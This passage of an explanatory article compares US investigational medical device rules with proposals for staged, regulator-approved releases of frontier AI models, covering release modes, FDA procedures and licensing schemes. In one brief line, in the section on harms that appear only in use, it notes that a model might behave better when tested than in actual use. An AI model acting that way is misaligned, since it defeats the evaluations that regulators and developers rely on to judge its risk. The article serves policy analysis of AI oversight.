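# Staged permissions for frontier AI releases, modeled on investigational medical device rules

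## Medical devices, frontier AI releases and what staging means

A staged permission is a legal rule under which a product reaches people in steps, and each wider step needs authorization based on evidence from the step before. United States law has such a rule for medical devices. Under an investigational device exemption, a company may try an unapproved device on a small, monitored group of patients before it may be sold. Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability when they are released. They often reach people in steps too, but their developers have mostly chosen the steps themselves. Device law is older and much better defined, so it is the easier place to start.

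### What counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. These range from tongue depressors and bedpans to programmable pacemakers and artificial pancreas systems, according to the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, counts more than 190,000 distinct devices.

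The statute defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. A product that achieves its main purpose through chemical action in the body is not a device and is usually a drug. Classification therefore depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. For example, a hypothetical app that suggests breathing exercises for relaxation would probably escape active FDA oversight as a low-risk wellness product, but the same app sold as a treatment for asthma would meet the definition of a device. For software, each function is considered separately. The FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for developers, has them list every function of a product and ask whether each has a medical purpose.

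### Why Congress acted in 1976

For most of the twentieth century, the FDA had little power over medical devices. Needleman, in *The Medical Device Amendments of 1976*, traces this to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, whose drafters were mostly thinking of simple products. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA to approve new drugs for both safety and effectiveness, but it did not require the same for devices.

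*Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026) describes how the law came about. President Nixon asked Congress for minimum device standards in October 1969. A government study group, the Cooper Committee, then recommended a system designed for devices, with three regulatory categories, instead of a copy of drug law. Several proposals followed but did not become law. Interest in legislation grew after users and doctors linked the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, to serious harm. Its maker had been free to sell it without first showing the FDA that it was safe. Congress held hearings over several years, and President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on May 28, 1976. Congress chose a standard of "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which is much weaker than proof that a device will do no harm.

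### Three classes and two main routes to market

The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products, such as elastic bandages. Their makers must meet general controls, which include registering with the FDA, listing and labeling their products, and reporting certain injuries and malfunctions. Class II covers moderate-risk products, such as consumer tests for genetic health risks. These must also meet special controls written for the type of device, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III covers high-risk products, such as silicone breast implants. Most Class III products need FDA approval before sale.

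A new type of device starts in Class III whatever its actual risk, according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*. Since 1997, makers have been able to request a lower class through the De Novo procedure if the new device poses only low to moderate risk. The default matters for any comparison with AI because it puts the burden on the company to show that its novel product is fairly safe.

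Most devices that undergo review before sale take a route called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the maker must supply data showing that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A predicate may itself have come through 510(k), so a chain of comparisons can run back to a product on sale before 1976.

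Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route. Sarata explains that PMA reviewers judge the safety and effectiveness of the device itself, whereas 510(k) reviewers only compare the device with another. A PMA application includes summaries of clinical and nonclinical studies. The FDA also inspects the manufacturing facility and generally takes a first-of-a-kind device to an advisory panel of outside experts.

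The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 records 4,151 submissions for 510(k) clearance and 90 in the category that covers original PMAs and major supplements to them. For submissions from fiscal 2023, the average total time to a decision was 127 days for 510(k)s and 302 days for the PMA group. A 510(k) device often reaches patients without a clinical study, so only some devices go through the staged human studies that make device law attractive as a model for AI.

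Congress also had to decide what to do about products already on sale. In a National Academies account of the drafting, a speaker named Hutt recalled that a 1958 law had given every food additive on the market three years to win FDA approval, a deadline neither the industry nor the agency could realistically meet. Under the 1976 law, the FDA sorted existing devices into classes and temporarily let some high-risk types go through 510(k). It was still working to settle their status in 2009. A permission for AI models would face the same difficulty on its first day because many capable models would already be in use.

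### How a frontier model reaches people

AI developers can give people access to a model in several ways, which differ in how much of that access the developer can later withdraw. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. She argues that more open access makes outside audits and research easier but makes risks harder to control. For frontier models, four kinds of access cover most releases.

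*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the developing organization. This is more than development because the system is already performing real tasks. Employees may use versions with weaker safeguards than customers would get, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. A company may also let an internal model change experimental code or launch training runs for other models. Outsiders see little of this because internal use produces no user reports or press reviews, and regulators learn mainly what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper contrast this with drug development, in which the FDA receives trial protocols and results before and during testing.

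In a preview, the developer gives selected organizations, called trusted partners, access to the model before its general release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) describes one example. At general access, the public or any paying customer can use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In a hosted release of this kind, the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can log activity, limit how fast anyone uses the model, and close accounts.

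Developers of open-weight models publish the model's weights for download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, modify it and pass it on. Solaiman notes that downloadable models support more robust research, but that misuse is hard to track and users can more easily disable safety controls such as content filters. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes usage monitoring as often, though not always, infeasible for open-weight developers.

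| Way of release | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own systems | Yes, though code and research already produced remain |
| Preview | Selected partners | Yes, if the developer keeps control of the weights |
| General access by app or API | The public or paying customers | Yes, with disruption for those who rely on the model |
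| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | No, once others have downloaded the weights |

Hosted access is reversible in practice. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline only days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive. But the table assumes that the weights stay where the developer put them. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Ending access also does not undo what people have already done with a model. An attacker who has used it to find a flaw in a hospital's software still knows about the flaw after the model goes offline.

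This asymmetry gives the steps a natural order. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends first releasing the model to a small, selected group through a hosted API, where the developer can easily update or shut down every copy. The developer would publish the weights only after this stage, and only if confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

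### Exposure and staged release

Exposure means the people, systems and uses that a product can affect at a given stage, including people who never use it. In a device study, the enrolled patients make up most of the exposure, and the investigators can count them. For an AI model, the number of users is a much poorer measure of exposure. Suppose one of 20 preview partners is a bank that lets the model rewrite its payment software. Every customer of the bank is then part of the exposure, even though the preview still has 20 partners.

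A staged release gives a model to successively larger or less vetted groups of users, with checks between the steps. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) used the term differently in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, applying it to OpenAI's publication of the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. Each size was open to everyone from the day it came out, so each step made a more capable model available without changing who had access. The steps were also irreversible, since anyone could download the models. Later writers usually use the term to mean widening access in stages. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes giving access to a progressively broader set of actors, with outside auditors or expert testers admitted before the general public.

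In either sense, the developer normally decides how to stage a release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that under the main proposals for graduated access, developers set the terms of their own interfaces, and it proposes that regulating bodies administer the tiers instead. A staged permission also transfers this authority to a regulator, but it makes each expansion of access depend on what the previous step revealed.

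### A test and a stage

Developers use tests to look for harm without exposing the public to it. Engineers can run a heart valve through millions of cycles on a machine, and a red team can deliberately attack an AI model to provoke dangerous behavior before anyone outside has access. In a staged release, developers allow limited exposure to learn what tests have not shown.

Device regulators use early human studies to fill gaps in non-clinical testing. According to the FDA's *Early Feasibility Studies (EFS) Program*, a small early study in humans may be appropriate when developers need clinical experience because "non-clinical testing is unavailable or inadequate" to move the device forward. Such a study can show how a patient's characteristics affect performance, or how doctors need to adjust their technique. Solaiman similarly observes that some impacts of an AI system may not be detectable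 before deployment. Developers still have to test first. If laboratory testing could have revealed a fault, discovering it in a patient or a customer's network is a failure of testing, even when staging keeps the damage small.

Current US policy on AI contains both a test and a stage. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The government's access is a test, provided the evaluators keep the model away from live systems, and the partner release is a stage because the partners use the model in their work.

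A stage is meant to produce evidence for the decision about the next stage, so limiting the number of users is not enough. A company might open a model to a few thousand customers because it lacks the computing power to serve more. That limits exposure, but it is only a slow launch unless someone is watching for harm and is prepared to stop the expansion. For frontier models, the current dispute is over who should decide whether a release moves to the next stage.

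Supporters of a staged permission would require official authorization before each wider release. *Certified Safe* (2024) doesn't go that far, but it urges serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI. Supporters of voluntary staging would leave the decision to developers, which fits the objection to "overly burdensome regulation" in the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Others would license particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients, rather than the general-purpose model itself, much as device law already looks to a product's intended use.

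## How investigational device rules limit and monitor human exposure

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980; 21 CFR Part 812) require a company to get permission from both the FDA and an ethics committee before it tests a risky new device on patients. The company needs permission again for most major changes. The FDA has amended the rules many times, most recently in December 2025.

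A hypothetical metal clip can show how the rules work. A cardiologist would guide the clip through a vein and leave it on a leaking heart valve. The company developing the clip is the study's sponsor, and the doctors who implant it are the investigators. The subjects are the patients who receive the clip and anyone in a comparison group.

The clip has no premarket approval, so the company could not normally ship it to a hospital. An investigational device exemption (IDE) lifts the approval requirement for the study, along with others such as registration and most manufacturing rules.

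### When a study needs FDA approval

The company first has to decide whether its clip is a significant risk device. The definition covers implants, devices represented as supporting or sustaining life, and devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, with a catch-all for other devices. In every case, the device must also pose a potential for serious risk to a study participant, though the definition sets no minimum probability. The clip qualifies easily because it would stay in the heart for years and could do serious damage if it came loose, so the company must apply to the FDA.

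The significant risk test covers only people in the study, so harm to a bystander would not by itself make a device significant risk. That limit is reasonable for a heart clip, but an AI model can harm people who never use it. A rule for models would therefore need a wider definition.

Now suppose the company had instead made a wristband that records the pulse, and judged that it posed no serious risk. It could take a lighter route. The Code of Federal Regulations treats such a study as already having an approved application, so the company sends the FDA nothing in advance. It must still do the following:

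- get approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on human subjects, after briefly explaining why the device is not a significant risk device
- make sure that investigators obtain informed consent
- label the device as investigational and obey the ban on promotion
- monitor the study, keep records and report problems.

The sponsor makes the first judgment about risk and has an obvious reason to choose the lighter route. The IRB is the main check on that judgment. If the board decides the wristband is a significant risk device, the study cannot start without FDA approval, and the sponsor must report the board's decision to the agency within five working days. The FDA can also, on its own initiative, tell a sponsor to apply for approval.

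Some studies are exempt from nearly all of these rules. These include studies of a device already cleared for sale, if doctors use it as its labeling indicates, and consumer preference testing that puts nobody at risk and does not aim to establish safety or effectiveness.

### The application and the 30-day clock

The company's application has two main parts. The first is a report of prior investigations, which covers all earlier laboratory, animal and human testing of the clip. The report must include copies of all adverse information, published or not, and summarize any other relevant unpublished information that the company has or could reasonably obtain.

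The second part is the investigational plan. In it, the company describes the study's purpose, length and protocol, the added risks to patients, and how it will reduce those risks. It also gives the number of patients and their age, sex and condition, and describes each part of the device and any changes it expects to make during the study. The plan includes written monitoring procedures and the name of any monitor, who will oversee the study's progress and may be a company employee.

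The application also describes how the company makes the clip and includes the consent forms, the labels and an example of the agreement every investigator must sign. If the company plans to charge for the clip, it must state the price and explain why the sale is not commercialization.

As far as the FDA is concerned, a study may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless it has notified the company that the study may not begin. The study may begin sooner if the FDA approves it by order. The FDA can also approve the study with modifications, disapprove it, or request more information. A company that receives such a request may treat it as a disapproval and ask for a hearing. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI models would have to decide whether a missed deadline counts as approval, as it does for most device studies, or as denial.

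Emergency research in which patients cannot give consent is an exception. These studies cannot begin until the FDA authorizes them in writing, however long that takes.

The FDA may refuse the application if it has reason to believe that the risks to the subjects outweigh the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge to be gained. It may also refuse if the science is unsound, the consent process is inadequate, or there is reason to think the device doesn't work. This standard is much easier to meet than the one for selling a high-risk device. The company must justify exposing a particular number of people in order to learn something, but it does not have to show reasonable assurance that the clip is safe and effective, since the study is meant to help find that out.

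### Ethics review and informed consent

The study needs approval from an IRB as well as the FDA. The IRB can demand changes or refuse, and it keeps reviewing the study after approving it. If the company later wants to add a hospital where the clip will be used, it needs IRB approval for that site and FDA approval of a supplement to its application.

Until both approvals arrive, a cardiologist may ask patients whether they would be interested in taking part, but may not ask for written consent or enroll anyone. Informed consent matters most in the earliest studies because so little is known about the device. *Pre-market clinical investigation approval pathways and the role of Early Feasibility Studies* (Banks, Buzelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 articles, concludes that consent in such studies must reflect both the elevated risk and the limited evidence. Consent forms should help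 patients understand what is being studied without overstating the chance that the device will help them.

If an investigator uses the clip on someone without informed consent, the investigator must report it to the company and the IRB within five working days. The company must then send a copy of the report to the FDA. On request, the FDA must also give a person who received an investigational device a copy of any report of adverse effects from that use.

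Consent works for the clip because the cardiologist knows who will receive it. The bank customers in the earlier example, whose payments depended on AI-written software, would have no similar chance to agree or refuse.

### Limits on use, promotion and price

The clip or its package must carry a warning that the device is "Limited by Federal (or United States) law to investigational use." Its labeling must also describe the relevant hazards and adverse effects. The company may not claim on the label or anywhere else that the clip is safe or effective for the use under study.

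The company also may not promote or test market the clip until the FDA has approved it for commercial distribution. It may charge patients or investigators no more than it needs to recover the costs of manufacture, research, development and handling. These limits reduce the incentive to treat a study as an early product launch. The company may not prolong the study unnecessarily. Because the clip is a Class III device, the company must promptly end the study if the results show that premarket approval cannot be justified.

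Other rules control the physical device. The company may ship clips only to qualified investigators in the study, and each investigator may use them only on patients he or she supervises. When the study ends, investigators return the remaining clips or dispose of them as the company directs.

Investigators record the batch number, the date each shipment arrived, and the names of everyone who received, used or disposed of a device. For each patient, they also record the date and time of each use. These records make it possible to count exposures in a device study. If one batch turns out to be faulty, the company should be able to find every patient who received a clip from it.

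### Reporting harm and stopping the study

The strictest reporting deadlines apply to what the Code of Federal Regulations calls an "unanticipated adverse device effect". The term covers a death or serious harm associated with the device if the plan or application did not identify the nature, severity or frequency of the problem. It also covers other serious, unanticipated problems that affect subjects' rights, safety or welfare.

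Suppose the company's plan predicted that one clip in a hundred would crack. If two of the first five crack and seriously injure the patients, the effect is unanticipated because it is far more frequent than predicted. Serious injuries that occur about as often as predicted do not trigger these deadlines. The quality of the original risk analysis therefore affects how quickly the FDA learns about harm.

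| Event | Who must act | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator learns of an unanticipated effect | The investigator reports it to the sponsor and the IRB | 10 working days |
| The sponsor first receives notice of the effect | The sponsor evaluates it immediately and reports the results to the FDA, all reviewing IRBs and participating investigators | 10 working days |
| The sponsor finds that the effect poses an unreasonable risk | The sponsor ends every part of the study that presents the risk | 5 working days after that finding, and no more than 15 after the first notice |
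| An IRB withdraws its approval | The sponsor notifies the FDA, other reviewing IRBs and participating investigators | 5 working days after learning of it |
| A significant risk study ends | The sponsor notifies the FDA, and later sends a final report | 30 working days for the notice, 6 months for the report |

The investigator must report and the sponsor must stop as soon as possible, so the deadlines are outer limits. But if a cardiologist took 10 working days to report a cracked clip and the company took another 15 to stop, five weeks would pass between the discovery and the end of the study. In a study of ten patients, few more people could receive the clip in that time, but five weeks would be a very long delay for an AI model with millions of users.

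A company that stops a study of a significant risk device needs new approval from both the IRB and the FDA to restart it. To restart a study of a lower-risk device, the company always needs IRB approval, and it also needs FDA approval if it stopped the study because an unanticipated effect posed an unreasonable risk.

Even when nothing goes wrong, the company sends progress reports to the FDA and the IRBs at least once a year and gives the FDA an updated list of investigators every six months. FDA staff may also inspect the study's sites and records.

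The FDA can withdraw its approval for any reason that would have justified refusing the application, such as the company breaking a condition of approval, leaving important information out of a report or monitoring the study poorly. The agency must normally give written reasons and offer a hearing first. But if it determines that continuing the study would create an unreasonable risk to public health, it can withdraw approval before any hearing. The company can still argue its case, but it cannot implant more clips in the meantime.

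### Changes during the study

Developers often want to change a new device's design because of what they learn from the first few patients. Part 812 sorts these changes by how much they could affect patients or the study's results.

A change to the investigational plan needs the FDA's prior approval unless it fits an exception, and it may need IRB approval too. If the company replaced the clip's locking mechanism with one that works on a different principle, it would have to submit a supplemental application and wait for approval. It would ordinarily have to do the same to enroll more patients than the plan allows, even if the first patients did well.

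The company may make some changes without asking the FDA first, but must notify it within five working days. A change to the device qualifies if it responds to information gathered during the study and doesn't significantly alter the design or basic principles of operation. A slightly smoother edge on the clip might qualify. A change to the protocol qualifies if it doesn't affect the validity of the data, the balance of risk and benefit, the scientific soundness of the plan, or the rights, safety or welfare of the subjects. For either kind of change, the company needs credible supporting information, such as test results or trial data.

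An investigator may also depart from the plan without prior approval to protect a patient in an emergency, but the company must report the departure to the FDA within five working days of learning about it. The company can report minor changes, such as a small correction to the consent materials, in its annual progress report.

Sponsors in the European Union have less freedom to change a study and, according to Banks and colleagues, generally have to resubmit if the change is substantial. AI developers also revise their products frequently, so a staged permission would need to separate routine updates from those that require a new decision. The device categories are a useful starting point, although it may be harder to tell in advance which changes are minor for a model than for a device.

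### Early feasibility, traditional feasibility and pivotal studies

The usual stages of device studies come from FDA guidance published in October 2013, which distinguishes three kinds of study by what the sponsor is trying to learn. Part 812 itself does not prescribe a series of studies.

An early feasibility study takes place before the design is final. It tests whether the basic idea works and looks for early signs of danger in a small number of people, generally fewer than 10 at the start, according to the guidance. A traditional feasibility study uses a final or nearly final design and gathers preliminary evidence for planning a larger trial. A pivotal study is meant to supply definitive evidence that the device is safe and effective for a stated use, so the sponsor must justify the number of patients statistically.

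The FDA does not require an early feasibility study, and it allows one only when further nonclinical testing could not practically answer an open question about the device. For the clip, that question might be how it behaves on a badly diseased valve in a living person.

The FDA may accept less laboratory and animal data for an early feasibility study than for a pivotal one. Endovascular Today's *The FDA EFS Program*, a 2026 review by two regulatory consultants, calls this "just-in-time testing". The company first does the tests that bear on basic safety and may postpone others until the design is settled. If it expects to redesign the device after five patients, it may learn little from an expensive long-term test of the first version. But *The FDA EFS Program* also reports that FDA reviewers sometimes demand the same testing as for a pivotal study, which removes much of the advantage.

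When the FDA accepts less evidence at the start, it expects closer supervision in return. Under graduated enrollment, the company treats a few patients and reviews the results before treating more. It may have to review each patient's outcome before the next one receives the device. In the clip study, for example, the company could delay the second operation until a scan showed the first patient's clip still in place after 30 days.

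Sources differ on how central staged enrollment is. Banks and colleagues list it among the recommended safeguards, along with independent safety oversight and preset criteria for pausing the study. According to Endovascular Today, the program does not emphasize treating patients in sequence. Protocols may instead start with patients whose anatomy makes the procedure easier, or with those with few other options, and provide for frequent, detailed reports to the FDA. Starting with easier cases protects the first patients, but early success may not carry over to harder cases.

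A company can combine or skip stages. Bio2 Medical's Angel Catheter was one of nine devices in the early feasibility program's pilot. RAPS's *Early Feasibility Studies for Devices* reports that two FDA officials said the pilot let the company skip a traditional feasibility study and shorten its pivotal study by months.

A company can move from an early feasibility study to a pivotal one by submitting a supplement to its existing IDE instead of applying for a new IDE. The supplement contains the early results, any further safety data and the plan for the larger study. The FDA has to approve the pivotal study, but it may do so before the early evidence is complete, and follow-up of the first patients can continue while the pivotal study begins. Endovascular Today advises companies to propose in advance how much early data they will need before the pivotal study can start, so that enrollment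 does not stall between the two.

### Staged approval and treatment use

The FDA can also create steps within a single study. Part 812 does not use the phrase "staged approval," but the agency described the practice in 2014 guidance on its IDE decisions. It approves enrollment of part of the planned group while the sponsor answers remaining questions, then decides whether to allow the rest. In a hypothetical pivotal study of 150 patients, the FDA might let the company enroll the first 20 while a longer durability test continued. This is the closest tool in device law to a staged permission for AI, because the regulator fixes the size of the first step and what the developer must show before taking the next.

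A treatment IDE widens access to an investigational device before it goes on sale, so that doctors can treat seriously ill patients outside the trial who have no satisfactory alternative. The device must be in a controlled trial for the same use, or have completed one, and the company must be actively seeking permission to market it.

For a serious disease, treatment use ordinarily begins after all the clinical trials are complete. If the disease is immediately life-threatening, which includes cases where death is reasonably likely within months, treatment use can begin earlier and on weaker evidence. The FDA may refuse to allow it if the available evidence gives no reasonable basis for concluding that the device may be effective and would not expose patients to an unreasonable and significant additional risk.

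Treatment use is still monitored. Doctors who use the clip this way have the duties of investigators, including obtaining informed consent, and the company reports on progress every six months until it files to market the device. The price may cover only manufacturing and handling, not research. The FDA can end treatment use if it interferes with enrollment in a controlled study or if a comparable treatment becomes available. If the FDA couldn't step in to protect enrollment, patients might choose guaranteed access to the clip over a trial that might put them in the comparison group, and the trial might never produce the evidence needed for the next decision.

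### How often companies use early feasibility studies

From the program's start through fiscal 2023, the FDA approved more than 430 early feasibility IDEs, and more than 4,000 people took part, according to *A Decade of Innovation in Medical Device Testing*, an account of the program by the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a public–private partnership. That is about nine people per study, so the program appears to keep early exposure small.

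The same account reports about 60 new submissions a year and says the FDA approves over 70% within 30 days, some with conditions. The chart behind these figures leaves out applications that sponsors withdrew, so the approval rate for all submissions could be lower. Endovascular Today instead reports about 60 approvals, not submissions, a year since fiscal 2017.

Review seems to have become much faster. *Regulation of Neurological Devices and Neurointerventional Endovascular Approaches for Acute Ischemic Stroke* gives a median time to full IDE approval of more than 400 days in 2011. Banks and colleagues report a median review period of around 30 days since 2014. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since full approval can take several rounds of review.

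Other steps often take longer than FDA review. Thirteen sponsors shared administrative data in 2017 for MDIC's *Early Feasibility Studies Metrics Collection 2017 and 2019*. The FDA had approved most of their early feasibility IDEs in the first 30-day cycle, and the largest barriers were administrative. MDIC now sets a target of 60 days each for regulatory approval, contracting and enrollment of the first patient.

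Much less is known about what happens after the early studies. Banks and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found that about 10% of the early feasibility studies approved from 2014 to 2017 had moved on to later-stage trials. Some companies may have run out of money or gone back to redesign the device, and some studies had been under way for only a few years, so the figure doesn't show that staging stopped the other 90% for safety reasons.

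There is also no good evidence on whether early studies lead to better or safer products. Endovascular Today notes that nobody has published a correlation between the number of new devices in early feasibility studies and the number that reach the market. In *Use of Early Feasibility Studies to Inform Development of Medical Devices*, Federici, Zurlo and colleagues (2024) searched clinical study registries and earlier reviews and found 559 early feasibility or similar studies worldwide, about 10% of which had been suspended, terminated, withdrawn or withheld. They concluded that the studies' effect on approval times and on safety after sale was still unclear.

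Secrecy is part of the problem. No public registry is dedicated to early feasibility studies, and the FDA generally will not disclose that an IDE exists until it approves the device for sale, unless someone has already made the study public. The agency may therefore know why a company abandoned its clip after six patients when other developers and their prospective patients do not.

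## The case for a staged permission for frontier models

Many supporters of a staged permission cite the FDA, though more often for how it regulates drugs than how it regulates devices. Proposals differ over whether a public authority should decide once, before release, or several times as use grows.

### What approval regulation means

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define the broader idea, which they call approval regulation. A regulator requires a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take "part or all" of that step. Because permission can be partial, the definition covers a staged permission as well as a single decision before release.

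Approval regulation needs both testing and a veto. A 2023 executive order required developers of some models to report test results to the US government, but it did not make their releases depend on those results. Officials who licensed companies without seeing any test data would have a veto but no test results to base it on.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers reinforce each other. A regulator can insist on particular test methods because it needs the results to make its decision. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator probably sets a stricter standard for release than they would set themselves. A company that expects to seek approval again also has a reason to behave well. This incentive is strong in medicine because the newest products earn the most, partly because of patents. Frontier developers also depend on a stream of new models, so the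 same incentive might work on them.

### Why a version for AI is plausible

Carpenter and Ezell do not recommend approval regulation for AI. They describe several ways it fits frontier models badly, and they concluded in 2024 that the conditions for an effective system might not exist yet. But they think it is too early to call the obstacles permanent. Much of their evidence comes from the FDA's history.

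The 1906 drug law let the federal government inspect drugs already on the market and remove them, but not block them before sale. Congress added premarket review in the 1930s and an effectiveness requirement in 1962. Crises prompted these changes, but regulators could make them work only because pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials had improved. A government could likewise start by requiring registration and incident reports for AI models, learn what goes wrong, and add the power to block releases once it had better tests.

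Carpenter and Ezell also respond to the fear that countries will compete by weakening their rules. European governments once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States but gradually moved toward the American standard.

Some features of the AI industry also make staged permissions easier to enforce. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it might notice an unreported project. The expense may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise, unless cheaper methods let many more firms compete.

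The historical argument is stronger evidence that approval regulation could develop than that it could develop in time. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe AI harm might occur while regulation is being built up gradually, and that its effects might be hard to recover from.

### Which proposals have stages

The most detailed scheme is *Certified Safe*, which borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 floating point operations, a measure of total computation that no model had reached when the report appeared. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would supervise each project as follows:

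1. The developer reports how much computation it plans to use. If the figure is above the threshold, the project enters the certification process.
2. Before training, the developer predicts what the model will be able to do at several points along the way, and shows that its safety and security measures are adequate. The regulator then authorizes training.
3. During training, the developer compares the model's abilities with the predictions. The regulator can pause the project if the model is becoming far more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on the requirements for release and on tests for each requirement.
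4. After training, the developer runs the tests. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing in advance which ones it will choose.
5. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets out where and how the developer may release it. Any other deployment is illegal.

The developer would then have to repeat capability tests, report incidents and admit inspectors, and the regulator could suspend or revoke the certificate. This scheme requires approval at many stages of the model's development, but it doesn't phase in public access. Once the regulator approves a public release, the number of users can jump from a few testers to millions.

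The deployment card could still support staging. Its requirements depend on the planned setting, so a model meant only for trusted employees might face fewer tests for bias than a public one. A developer whose model fails a requirement may ask to release it in a narrower setting. A regulator could stage permission by issuing a series of cards, each for a wider group than the last, although *Certified Safe* does not describe such a series.

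Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop draw more directly on the FDA in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). They compare medical devices with foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons* describes the paper as applying the FDA's principles for high-risk devices. Stein and Dunlop stress the regulator's role before the final decision, pointing out that the FDA approves developers' testing protocols and does not simply wait for the results. Their title still refers to one main threshold, the sale.

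Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) came closer to a staged permission in *Frontier AI Regulation*. As one option, they discussed a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop it. They thought licensing would be justified only for the riskiest AI activities and could be excessive for the models of 2023. The paper's many co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim.

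Their proposed safety standards tie the terms of deployment to the assessed risk:

- If a severe risk is extremely unlikely, frontier AI rules add no restrictions.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain quite uncertain, the developer monitors use carefully and limits who may receive the weights. After a period such as 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, these limits could end.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer might verify customers' identities, prohibit certain applications or restrict further training of the model.
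- If the developer cannot confidently reduce a severe risk, it does not deploy the model.

A developer can release a model whose risks are uncertain under conditions that may be loosened later if evidence from its use supports doing so. New evidence can also lead to tighter limits. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light version of the risk assessment about every three months. Their proposal does not require new permission each time the number of users grows, so it is a partly staged system built around a single license.

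Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called in October 2026 for an AI approval system modeled on the FDA. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the podcast interview, describes a single approval step. Hinton pointed out that a drug company must persuade the FDA before it can sell a new medicine, which he said costs about a billion dollars, and he wanted at least a comparable requirement for AI. He guessed that the situation could become much worse within a year or two because people are already using AI to improve AI.

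Hinton had recently attended a closed briefing with US senators. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese report on the interview, he left slightly more optimistic but cautioned that the senators who attend such meetings already care more about AI risk than most.

The investigational device exemption features less in this debate than its stages might suggest. *Safe before sale* draws on device law, while *Certified Safe* relies mainly on aircraft certification and Hinton on drug approval. Anderljung and colleagues cite a close parallel in aviation, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate and fly under special restrictions while their makers test them. They use the comparison to support licensing model development, not to propose release to successive groups of users.

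### The argument for stages

The argument for a staged permission depends on four premises:

1. Some harms appear only when people use a model in real conditions.
2. A developer can keep early exposure small.
3. Evidence from early use can help predict harm at a larger scale.
4. Someone can stop the next expansion if the evidence is bad.

If all four hold, a government can learn about a model's risks while relatively few people are exposed to them. Otherwise, the stages may only slow the release.

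#### Harms that appear only in use

Anderljung and colleagues expect surprises after release because a large public tries things that a small test team would not, and because people connect the model to new tools. People also invent techniques that make an existing model more capable. *Certified Safe* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This immediately improved models already capable enough to use it.

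Better tests would catch some of these problems, but testers mostly look for what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better when tested than in actual use.

Not every disaster supports this premise. *Certified Safe* opens with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company began selling in 1937 after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. It contained a solvent that killed more than 100 people. A toxicity test would have revealed the danger without exposing anyone, so the case strongly supports mandatory testing but only weakly supports stages.

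#### Keeping early exposure small

The developer of a hosted model can limit access to a few known users. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model quickly, which may mean not publishing its weights. They also advise against uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous. A hospital that let a model run its intensive care unit, for example, might be unable to switch it off safely.

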